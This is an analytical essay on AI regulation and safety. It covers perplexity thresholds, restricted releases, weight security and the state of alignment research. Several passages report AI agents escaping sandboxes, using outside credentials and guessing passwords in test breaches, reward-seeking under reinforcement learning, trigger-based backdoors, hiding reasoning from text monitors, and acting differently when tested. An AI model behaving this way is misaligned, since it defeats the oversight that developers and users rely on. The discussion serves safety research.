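Even within one company, equal steps on the scale do not mean equal progress. Part of any text is unpredictable, so no model's error can fall below a certain floor, and nobody knows where that floor is. If it were 0.6, going from 1.0 to 0.8 would halve the avoidable error, and so would going from 0.8 to 0.7. Regulators who spaced their limits evenly would therefore allow larger and larger jumps in ability between one limit and the next.

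These faults make perplexity unsuitable as the only limit, but a sharp fall in a model's perplexity could still be a useful signal that the model needs much closer testing. The developer would then know to strengthen its test environment before finding out what the model could do.

### What the tests can miss

Abilities can appear suddenly. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year when a new model, with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, started producing groundbreaking results. Nobody could have predicted from the earlier scores when this would happen. Pachocki expects more such changes in the next range and says developers may not be testing for them today. Anthropic lists the possibility of sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its risk assessment, and thezvi doubts that the biology tests would detect a jump in advance.

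A model can also become more capable after it has passed its tests. According to Pachocki, GPT-4's skill at reasoning in steps led OpenAI to train for that skill, which produced the modern reasoning models. GPT-4 already had part of this ability in 2023, but people had not yet learned to bring it out. This is most worrying for open-weight models, because anyone who discovers a better technique can apply it to their own copy.

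Models also often suspect that they are being tested. Anthropic says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

### Blocking on uncertainty

A regulator does not have to be sure that a model is dangerous before blocking it. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, M the cost of launching it if it is, and F the cost of blocking it if it is not. Blocking has the lower expected cost when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or

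p > F / (F + M)

If launching a dangerous model would be 99 times as harmful as blocking a safe one, the regulator should block any model with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. Poor tests are then a reason for more caution, and a developer that wants to launch has to produce better evidence.

Anthropic followed a mild version of this rule in 2025. Its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports that the company could not rule out that Opus 4 would give significant help with dangerous weapons. Anthropic released the model anyway, with the stricter safeguards meant for models that could give such help.

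This kind of caution inconveniences many harmless users. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Fable 5's safeguards interrupted roughly 5% of ordinary requests. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in 10,000 is malicious and that the safeguards catch 99% of those. Out of a million requests, they would correctly stop 99 and wrongly stop about 50,000, so only about one in 500 blocked requests would be malicious. False alarms will far outnumber real ones whenever malicious users are rare.

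Most of these false alarms did little harm, since Anthropic passed the blocked requests to an older model instead of refusing them. thezvi thought the realistic alternative to Fable with clumsy safeguards was no Fable at all, which would have left customers using the older model for everything. But a biologist whose legitimate work looked dangerous might have barely been able to use the new model.

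Developers can make their safeguards block fewer requests over time. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85%, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic says its safeguards are just as robust. If that is right, many of the earlier blocks added no safety. Anthropic could find this out only because it had released the model and could see which requests the safeguards stopped.

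Blocking a whole model is far more disruptive than blocking a request, because every user loses the model. It is also harder to learn from, since nobody finds out what the model would have done. Current tests can hardly justify the confidence that a 1% cutoff requires, so a regulator using one might have to refuse every new frontier model, which would amount to the halt that MIRI wants.

A company can briefly pause an activity on far weaker evidence than a regulator would need to ban a model, because a mistaken pause usually just delays an experiment. Under the rules OpenAI adopted after the Hugging Face attack, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

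## How much time restricted access buys

Restricting access to a model delays only those who have no substitute for it. A government with an equally good model loses nothing when a company restricts access, but a small firm may have to go without. The value of a restriction therefore depends on who has to wait for a substitute and for how long.

### Routes to a substitute

A substitute for a restricted model only needs to be good enough for a particular purpose. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that a model may replace a restricted one for finding security holes but not for carrying out a complete break-in.

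Building a comparable AI model independently is usually slow. The leading US companies have roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as their Chinese rivals, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* The think tank IFP estimates that this advantage alone should put the US companies about 13 months ahead.

IFP estimates that distillation, or training on a restricted model's outputs, recovers about half of that. In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Chinese companies had collected about 16 million exchanges with its models. By September, a single campaign by Alibaba had collected 151 million. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use classifiers to detect such campaigns. Anthropic says early evidence suggests the new defences cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, though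 it expects distillers to find ways around them. Hiding the reasoning protects programming ability less, because customers can still see what the model does and test the code it writes.

People an AI company would turn away can buy access from a reseller. ChinaTalk describes a Chinese grey market of "transfer stations" that pass requests to Claude through computers abroad. Some also sell their customers' prompts and Claude's replies as training data, which helps buyers distill the model.

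Anyone who steals a model's weights gets an exact copy and doesn't need time to catch up. Open-weight releases are the easiest way to get a model, at least for anyone with the hardware to run it. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model Kimi K3, recommends running it on at least 64 AI accelerators, which a national laboratory may have but a small hospital will not.

An adversary can try all these routes at once and needs only one to work. If each succeeds at random at a constant rate, the rates add up:

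λ = λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + …

The average wait is then 1/λ. Suppose that open-weight releases alone would supply a substitute after one year on average, and that theft and distillation would each take two years. The combined rate is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 per year, and the average wait is six months. Making theft impossible would lengthen the wait only to eight months, because the other routes remain.

### Adversaries and defenders

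Commey uses this reasoning to compare sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, with the many separate defenders who maintain software and protect networks. The adversaries can use every route, but defenders with little money often cannot, and most of them would not steal a model anyway.

Let λ_S be the rate at which sophisticated adversaries find a substitute and λ_D the rate for defenders. The baseline sets them at 0.95 and 0.70 per year, so adversaries wait 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43 years. The next step is to add up the time each group can expect to spend with a substitute, giving less weight to later years. If ρ is the discount rate, the total for a group with rate λ is

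A = λ / (ρ × (λ + ρ))

A rises with λ, so restriction gives adversaries an advantage in access exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D. With ρ at 0.35, A is about 2.09 years for adversaries and 1.90 years for defenders, an advantage of roughly two months.

That result weakens the case for restricting a model to protect defenders, but it does not show that the company should publish the weights. Opportunistic attackers would use a dangerous model if it were free and easy to get, but they will not steal or distill one. For them λ is close to zero, so almost all of them still lack access when the weights are published.

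A release benefits the share of a group that still lacks a substitute after t years, which is e^(−λt). At the baseline rates, after one year, this is 39% of sophisticated adversaries, 50% of defenders and nearly 100% of opportunists. Advocates of open weights have to show that what the defenders gain outweighs what both groups of attackers gain. Their case also depends on defenders being slower than sophisticated adversaries to find substitutes. If λ_S were 0.2 and λ_D were 1.5, release would help 82% of the sophisticated adversaries and only 22% of the defenders.

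### A head start for selected defenders

A developer can try to change the order by giving the model to selected defenders first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The head start works if those defenders put their protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the developer releases the model more widely. Commey gives the probability as

P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

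Here μ is the rate at which the selected defenders finish, so they take 1/μ years on average. As before, λ is the rate at which sophisticated adversaries find a substitute, and τ is the length of the window in years. The fraction in front is the chance that the defenders would finish before the adversaries if there were no deadline. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one of the two finishes before the window closes.

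Take μ = 2.5, λ = 0.95 and a three-month window. The defenders need about five months on average and the adversaries a little over a year, which sounds comfortable. The probability is

2.5/3.45 × (1 − e^(−3.45 × 0.25)) ≈ 0.72 × 0.58 ≈ 42%

The defenders usually fail here because the restricted-access period ends too soon. Doubling it to six months raises their probability of success to about 60%. Doubling their working speed instead raises it to about 65%, without anyone having to wait longer for the model.

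Now let the defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5) and the adversaries three months (λ = 4), with a window of a full year:

0.5/4.5 × (1 − e^(−4.5 × 1)) ≈ 0.11 × 0.99 ≈ 11%

Even if access stayed restricted forever, this figure could not rise above one in nine. Announcing a year's head start for defenders is therefore of little use as information unless the developer also knows how fast they can work. Hardly anyone publishes repair times. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that checks security holes found with AI and passes them to the people who can repair them, but the announcement didn't include any repair times.

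The formula probably overstates the defenders' chances, because it describes one typical deployment, whereas an attacker can choose among all the organisations that have not finished theirs. If 42% of hospitals are ready in time, an attacker can still target the other 58%.

It also treats attackers' and defenders' progress as independent, although a published fix can show attackers where the vulnerability was. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

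### Four release policies

Commey also compares four policies on welfare, meaning a model's benefits minus its harms, in arbitrary units. Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries can remove the safeguards from open weights but the safeguards still deter some opportunists.

| Policy | Welfare at the baseline | Share of 2,048 points where it came first |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
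| Selected defenders first, then open weights | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

Each of the 2,048 points is a different combination of 13 inputs, such as the amount of opportunistic misuse and how fast defenders work. Commey chose illustrative ranges for all the inputs to show how the competing effects interact, and did not estimate the ranges from data.

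Each share is therefore the proportion of a chosen set of assumptions under which a policy comes first, so 43.6% is not the probability that publishing a model with safeguards is the right decision. The shares change with the assumptions chosen. Controlled access came first at 7.7% of the points when the ranges were narrower and at 32.3% when they were wider.

The comparison is more useful for showing which assumptions matter. Controlled access won at 2.5% of the points in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse and at 38.2% in the highest. The speed of adversaries had a smaller effect, with controlled access winning at 25.3% of the points in the slowest quarter and 12.9% in the fastest. A regulator would therefore learn at least as much from studying how many ordinary criminals would use an open model as from estimating how soon foreign governments will catch up.

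The ranking also depends on the cost assigned to an irreversible loss. Someone who thinks a particular model could cause a catastrophe would enter a much larger figure, and controlled access would then easily rank first. The calculation cannot settle that person's disagreement with someone who expects ordinary cybercrime.

### Measured gaps

Nobody has measured λ for the adversaries that matter most, but several groups have measured how far one set of models trails another. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the cyber abilities of open-weight models and compared the results with those of earlier closed models, whose weights the developers keep private. The other estimates below cover either open-weight models or Chinese ones, and most of the top-ranked open-weight models are now Chinese.

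| Source and date | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, cyber abilities | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, cyber abilities | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | 4 months |
| ChinaTalk, December 2026 | Chinese and US models | 7 months, or about 9 counting unreleased models |
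| Amodei, reported by Mathur, November 2026 | Chinese and US models | 6–12 months |

There is no clear trend in how far open-weight models trail closed ones. AISI had found a gap of 6 to 10 months for models released through most of 2025, so open-weight models were catching up on its tests. On Epoch AI's general index, however, the gap grew from about three months in October 2025 to about four in May 2026.

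The measured gap depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones. This is probably because developers can prepare their models for questions they have seen. Kimi K3's results call for caution for the same reason. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), it beat Claude Fable 5, which was then about five weeks old, on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published.

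A short gap in time can also mean a large gap in ability. Epoch AI's four-month gap corresponded to 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber work when it came out, but that it was still significantly weaker than the best closed US models.

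AISI treats the gap as preparation time for defenders. A rough check on the baseline is to assume that sophisticated adversaries simply wait for open weights, for 6.5 months on average. λ is then about 1.85, nearly twice Commey's figure. With μ still at 2.5, the chance of success falls from 42% to 38% for a three-month window and from 70% to 57% for a one-year window. The baseline may somewhat overstate the benefit of restriction, but the difference is small for short windows.

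These gaps, however, date from a period when the leading US developers were releasing most of their models, so their rivals could distil them. ChinaTalk argues that if US companies held their models for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, and the true gap might hardly change. If distillation stopped completely and IFP's figures are right, the gap would be about 13 months and λ about 0.92, almost exactly the baseline. Commey's calculation holds λ fixed whatever the developer does, so it may understate how much time a restriction buys.

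### Mythos Preview's short lead

Several of these delays ran at once in the restricted release of Mythos Preview, but they did not hold everyone back. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that an unauthorised group reached the model on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced the programme, through access that Anthropic had given a contractor.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Mythos was announced. AISI counts the two models' gains in cyber ability among the largest it has seen since it began testing. The Frontier Model Forum reports that Mythos was the first model to complete every task in the CyBench benchmark, and that a version of GPT-5.5 soon solved one of AISI's complex simulated networks. At the baseline rate, only about one in ten defensive deployments would be finished within 16 days.

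GPT-5.5 was a much worse substitute for criminals than for other users, though. It ran on OpenAI's servers, where the company could refuse requests and ban users, so criminals would first have had to get past its safeguards. Anthropic's lead was also longer than the public dates suggest, because it had been using Mythos since February. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding the model back until June.

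Open-weight models were slower to catch up. In mid-October the best of them on Epoch AI's cyber index, GLM-5.3, was at a level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, around the spring of 2026. It is unclear whether it had matched Mythos Preview. The restriction therefore delayed criminals who could not get past the safeguards on hosted models by about half a year, and possibly more.

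Safeguards on commercial models also slowed defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July, it had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The commercial models it tried first refused because the records contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face completed the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own computers. One case cannot show how often this happens, but it is an argument for letting vetted investigators switch off such safeguards in an emergency. Hugging Face itself recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models and having a self-hosted model ready.

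### Protecting the weights

All of this assumes that nobody steals the weights. A theft would end the delay immediately for the thief, and perhaps soon afterwards for everyone else. Gekker and colleagues warn that a thief could remove the safeguards and distribute the model widely, which would make the restricted model open-weight.

The usual scale for the security of model weights comes from a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND. The report, which Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarises, identified 38 distinct attack methods and defined five security levels. At level 3 a system can probably stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. Level 4 should stop most ordinary operations by the most capable states, and level 5 might stop even their top-priority operations.

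*Closing the AI Security Gap* put the frontier companies at roughly level 3 in mid-2026. Anthropic's security standard at the time was consistent with this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes the list of attackers the standard covers, which includes organised criminals, corporate spies and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. Protection against states that specifically target Anthropic's weights falls under a higher standard, which the company expects to need later. Anthropic already had some level 4 measures, such as allowing only approved programs to run, and has since moved its most sensitive models to highly restricted clusters.

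Level 5 would require a company to work very differently. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts who are years ahead of public knowledge and can spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation. The draft requires a network with no outside connections. Within that network, the systems that handle the weights sit in separate enclaves, each in a single building, and run only code that the company has tested and signed. Nobody may enter the most sensitive areas alone.

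A physical limit on how fast data can leave the enclave is meant to work even when everything else has failed. The time needed to copy a model out is

time = size of the weights / permitted data rate

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each parameter takes one byte, copying a model of that size would take about 2.6 days at 100 megabits per second, but about 260 days at 1 megabit per second, which gives the company far longer to notice. Limiting transfers to the slower speed would also hinder legitimate work, because large amounts of data would have to be moved on encrypted disks and training one model across several sites might become impossible.

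The task force behind the draft wants companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. This is difficult partly because current AI chips do not fully protect the weights from the computer they are plugged into, and the chip makers' security plans do not cover physical attacks. It is also unclear whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

A developer that protects a model's weights can still lose the algorithmic insights behind them. RAND notes that these insights are harder to guard because they leak through conversations and visible screens as well as files. A rival who learns a better training method still has to build the model, but will finish it sooner.

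How much delay securing a model's weights adds depends on how soon a comparable model will be available another way. If an open-weight substitute will appear in four months anyway, stealing the model gains the thief at most four months. If the developer is two years ahead, a theft could give away the whole lead. Strong security therefore matters most for the models that developers hold back longest, including those they never release.

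### When the agent itself is the danger

Commey's calculation is about misuse, in which a person obtains a capability and uses it to do harm. It fits only part of the problem Karnofsky raised, because an agent that pursues goals nobody gave it can do harm without an adversary finding a substitute.

Stricter vetting of customers would not have prevented the test breaches of 2026, because developers and their contractors were running the models. Google's Gemini, for example, guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in two others, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

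Restricted access still helps a little, because an agent with fewer users has fewer opportunities to go wrong. If a model causes a serious accident on average once every million hours of work, cutting its use from 10 million hours to 100,000 lowers the expected number of accidents from 10 to 0.1. But one accident may be enough if the agent can copy itself somewhere its developer cannot reach.

Withholding a model does little to prevent misuse once an equally capable one is freely available, because criminals can use that one instead. But each new agent adds its own risk of misalignment, however many others are already running. A developer can therefore fairly cite rivals' similar models as a reason to relax restrictions meant to prevent misuse, but not as a reason to launch an agent it cannot control.

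Restricting access to prevent misuse gives defenders time to repair their systems, while restricting access to a misaligned agent gives its developer time to study and correct it. A rival's release does not end the second kind of delay, although competition may tempt the developer to end it early.

Weight security can protect against both theft and an agent's escape. A slow connection out of an enclave would hinder an agent trying to copy its own weights as much as a spy trying to steal them. Thiergart and colleagues treat such an agent as a distinct kind of insider threat and expect the defences to overlap substantially. Their first draft contains no measures specific to agents of this kind.

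## What alignment research has delivered

In 2012 Karnofsky thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would come to seem nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant. If he was right about this, even excellent alignment theory would be wasted effort. He separately estimated that even a carefully designed AGI would probably end in disaster.

Karnofsky described several ways this could happen. Specialised AI tools might improve so much before AGI arrived that people could prepare for it far better than any early theorist could. The tools might also change the world so much that the theory no longer applied. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use.

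Developers might also make AI systems safe without treating safety as a separate problem. Karnofsky believed that the programmers of Watson, IBM's quiz-playing computer, could judge its intelligence only by comparing its answers with a well-informed person's. The only test of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, was how helpful it was. For both programs, "intelligent" more or less meant "does what the programmer wants".

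### The concept and the theory

Karnofsky made this forecast about a concept, and so far it has been mostly wrong. He also expected the institute's theory to end up irrelevant, and he has been mostly right about that so far.

Developers use the concept all the time, usually calling it alignment. OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model did not reliably stay within its authority. If ability guaranteed good behaviour, the model would not have had this problem. Karnofsky was forecasting a time when AGI was close or already here, so he could still be right. But it would be odd if the distinction between ability and good behaviour stopped mattering just as agents became more powerful.

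His idea that safety might come along with ability was partly right. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and developers use those predictions to reward the first model. Dung and Mai explain in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) that a model fresh from pre-training behaves erratically and follows instructions poorly. RLHF makes it more useful and less likely to do harm.

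Scores in several of Anthropic's recent system cards also fit this idea. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an automated measure of misalignment fell by about 16% as the pre-trained models got larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, warned in December 2026 that models had also become more aware of being evaluated, so part of the fall may reflect good behaviour that appears only in tests.

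The theory has done much worse. The institute expected designers to choose a utility function and build an AGI around it to an unusually rigorous standard. Leading developers instead train a large network on text and then shape its behaviour with examples and rewards. Anthropic has a plain-language "constitution" that describes the values it wants Claude to have. The document's main writer, the philosopher Amanda Askell, says in W Magazine's *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?* that developers should teach models to be good "in the same way we teach people to be good". Philosophers, legal scholars, AI researchers and two Catholic priests commented on the constitution.

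This approach avoids having to define human values mathematically, which both Karnofsky and the institute thought was extremely hard. Training on much of what people have written already gives a model a fair representation of what they mean by "honest". Yudkowsky's old worry that an AI might understand such things without caring about them is still reasonable. MIRI has shifted from research to policy.

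Early theorists were better at finding problems than at solving them. Yudkowsky's specialist saw from AIXI's equations that it would try to seize control of its reward, and researchers now study milder forms of the same behaviour in real models. They are also still working on the shutdown problem that Yudkowsky put to Steinhardt. Dung and Mai mention POST agents, which are designed not to resist being switched off, as a fallback if ordinary training starts to produce models that do resist.

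Experiments revealed other problems. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues tested models with a backdoor that made them misbehave only when the prompt contained a certain trigger. Three standard kinds of safety training, used together, could fail to remove the backdoor. A year later, Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code, and the models then behaved badly on many unrelated subjects. These experiments support Yudkowsky's view that good behaviour in familiar situations is weak evidence about unfamiliar ones. But researchers chose the training that caused the bad behaviour, so the results don't show how often ordinary training would cause it.

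### Fewer escapes from the sandbox

The clearest recent improvement is in Anthropic's sandbox tests. A sandbox is a closed-off environment where a model can work without touching anything else. Anthropic deliberately weakened one and recorded how often its models used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios. Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3%, and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, in 3.1%, Help Net Security reported.

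That is a large fall within a few months, in the kind of behaviour that got Mythos 5 into real systems during testing. It is also far from zero. An agent that misbehaved independently in 3.1% of such situations would do so at least once in 50 of them with probability

1 − 0.969⁵⁰ ≈ 79%

Real sandboxes should be harder to escape than one that Anthropic weakened on purpose. But Mythos 5.2 said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, so it may have behaved better than it would have outside one. The comparison also can't show which change in training caused the improvement, because the models differ in many ways.

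### Training that teaches models to please the grader

A model that does well in training may be trying to help its users or to satisfy whatever assigns its score. The two aims usually lead to the same answer. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a lab that tests models for deceptive behaviour, describe a way to tell the two aims apart.

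Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed whose preference it followed. In an invented example, the grader likes short answers and the users like long ones. Versions from later in the run followed the grader's preference more often.

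This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can push a model towards seeking reward. It comes from one run, which included no safety training, so it doesn't show that released models have the same tendency or that safety training would fail to remove it. The researchers also had to create the conflict themselves. A model that sides with its grader on how long an answer should be might not do so when the result would hurt someone.

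Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for working out why such tendencies spread. Van der Weij and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, use it to measure the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They have checked it against several kinds of reinforcement learning.

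A toy calculation shows why such measurements could be useful. If each training step multiplies the odds of a bad habit by 1.1, a habit that starts in one attempt in 10,000 takes about 48 steps to reach 1% of attempts and another 48 to reach half. A developer who only counted bad behaviour would see very little of it in the first 48 steps, but if they could measure the pressure, they would know much earlier that the habit was on course to become common.

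The framework also predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 training attempts. If they are spread evenly over 10 environments, a trick that works in only one environment can earn a reward up to 1,000 times. If they are spread evenly over 1,000 environments, it can earn a reward only up to 10 times. Working out what the grader rewards can succeed in all 10,000 attempts either way, so its advantage over such tricks grows as training becomes more varied.

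This prediction is unwelcome because developers want varied training, which produces more capable models. It is also relevant to OpenAI's proposal to limit pre-training by perplexity. IT之家 reports that Kaplan warned such a limit could make developers rely more on reinforcement learning, where faulty rewards can teach agents to pursue scores.

Trait Selection Decomposition is current theory but differs from what the institute had in mind. It describes how training changes the systems that developers already build, and experiments can prove it wrong. It doesn't define good goals, and researchers still have to think of a harmful trait before they can measure the pressure towards it. The first post in the series, on how this science might reduce AI risk, gives Apollo's views, which the other organisations may not share.

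### Failures too rare to see

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, is trying to estimate how often a model will fail catastrophically without waiting to see it fail, an aim closer to the institute's original ambition. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the plan. Researchers would detect structure as it forms in the model during training, then use it to improve a program that predicts the model's behaviour from its mechanisms. Given a description of the inputs the model will receive, the program would estimate the probability of catastrophe. Developers would then train the model to lower that estimate.

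Suppose a model fails only when two unrelated internal conditions occur together, and each occurs once in 1,000 inputs. In 10,000 tests, each condition would occur about ten times, but the expected number of failures is 0.01, so testers would almost certainly see none. Someone who understood the mechanism could multiply the two rates to get a failure rate of one in a million.

ARC is still trying to develop the estimators this would require. Karnofsky's doubts about untested theory would apply to them too, since their estimates would depend on describing the inputs and defining catastrophe correctly. A model trained against the estimate could also learn to exploit the estimator's mistakes. But the plan directly addresses the main weakness of ordinary testing, which is that people learn little from it about very rare failures.

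### The retreat from full explanation

Interpretability researchers have spent years trying to see inside AI systems, which Yudkowsky had thought might make friendly AI easier.

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how researchers looked for single neurons that represented single concepts, such as cats, failed to find them, and had more success in 2023 with combinations of neurons. If one pair of neurons can represent "cat" and another pair "chair", a network can represent far more concepts than it has neurons. The 512 neurons in one small experimental model form 130,816 pairs. Researchers used other AI systems to map the combinations and found one that seemed to represent God.

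By 2024 or 2025 much of this had proved unreliable. Teams that mapped the same model got different maps. The combination for God could respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no apparent connection to religion. For practical tasks such as detecting lies, the maps generally worked no better than simpler methods.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could try to solve directly. Anthropic's team made a similar change over the following year. Lindsey (2026) explained on 3 December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

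Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and other work has become urgent. Developers rely heavily on reading what a model writes as it reasons, but newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A monitor that reads only text will miss more as this continues, so developers need one that examines the model's internal activity.

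The break-ins of 2026 created more work of this kind. Investigators wanted to know what the models were "thinking" when they attacked real systems, including whether they believed the targets were part of an exercise. This question is easier to answer than how the whole network works, and developers can use the answer to identify what to fix.

Some of the new tools translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language. One of them, which Anthropic calls a natural language autoencoder, converts the activity into text and can rebuild the original activity from that text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Checking a translation is hard because nobody has an independent record of what the model was thinking.

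Some researchers still seek fuller explanations. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued that people can already understand most of the neurons in very large models. In a preliminary check of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of the units examined had one main job. Some people at OpenAI called this a historic breakthrough. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi called it important work but thought the excitement was excessive, partly because the 90% was not comparable with an earlier figure of 1.7%. Knowing each neuron's main job would not reveal what a network was planning, much as knowing every employee's job title would not reveal a company's plans.

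Anthropic's decision seems right if dangerous agents are only a year or two away, because a partly reliable monitor would then be more useful than an unfinished theory. But regulators who wanted proof that a model had no hidden goals would need something closer to the full explanation, and fewer people are now working on it.

### Shared failures

Combining safeguards, as Google DeepMind does, helps much less if they tend to fail together. Dung and Mai give the two extremes. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, independently, all fail together with probability

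0.1¹⁰ = 0.0000000001

If all ten fail in exactly the same circumstances, however, the risk is still 10%, and nine of them add nothing.

Real safeguards are somewhere in between. Let s be the probability of a condition that defeats all of them, such as a model that learned early in training to deceive people. If that condition is absent, let each of n safeguards fail independently with probability q. The risk is then

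P = s + (1 − s) × qⁿ

With s at 5% and q at 10%, three safeguards leave a risk of about 5.1%. A fourth of the same kind lowers it only to 5.01%, and adding more can never bring it below 5%. If the fourth safeguard instead fails 30% of the time but does not depend on the shared condition, the risk falls to 0.3 × 5.1%, or about 1.5%. A fairly poor safeguard can therefore reduce risk more than a good one if it fails for different reasons from the others.

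To see how much alignment methods overlap, Dung and Mai compared seven of them against seven conditions that might defeat them:

- developers are unwilling or unable to pay the method's costs;
- AI abilities become extreme or increase in jumps;
- models learn to deceive early in training;
- AI systems collude with each other;
- narrow training makes a model misbehave broadly, as insecure code did;
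- judging work is about as hard as doing it;
- good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

| Method | How it works | Conditions that defeat it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | People's judgements supply the reward | 5 | 0 |
| AI feedback | An AI system judges outputs by written principles | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 | 0 |
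| Debate | Two AI systems argue and a person picks the winner | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter internal patterns linked to ideas such as honesty | 2 | 0 |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but is not an agent | 1 | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | People split hard tasks among weaker AI systems, then train a stronger one on the results | 2 | 0 |

These are judgements, not experimental results, and some are shaky. For example, the paper's table lists two conditions for iterated amplification, but its text adds deception and collusion.

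It is still worrying that the methods that are easy to add to current training (RLHF, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization) have nearly all the same weaknesses. Scientist AI, a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues that resembles Karnofsky's tool-AI, avoids most of them and is the only method not threatened by bad generalization. But it would probably be much less capable for the foreseeable future, so companies have little reason to build it.

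Dung and Mai suggest combining debate with representation engineering because the two methods together cover almost every condition. But nobody had shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model. Cost also differs from the other conditions because a second method adds to it, so it cannot make up for a developer's refusal to pay for the first.

The analysis leaves out monitoring and governance, which the two researchers consider promising because they work so differently from the techniques it covers. For example, a limit on what an agent can access does not depend on how well honesty training generalizes. This is a strong reason to fund security measures even if alignment research is going well. It also means another variation on RLHF may add less protection than its test results suggest.

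### Safer products, faster launches

Some critics think alignment research has brought dangerous launches closer. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, called practical alignment work "extremely accelerationist" because it made AI attractive to customers, investors and governments. Nielsen thought AI would still be getting only minor newspaper coverage if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users could easily get to do terrible things. Nielsen compared alignment techniques to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb explodes, since nobody would build bombs that went off at random.

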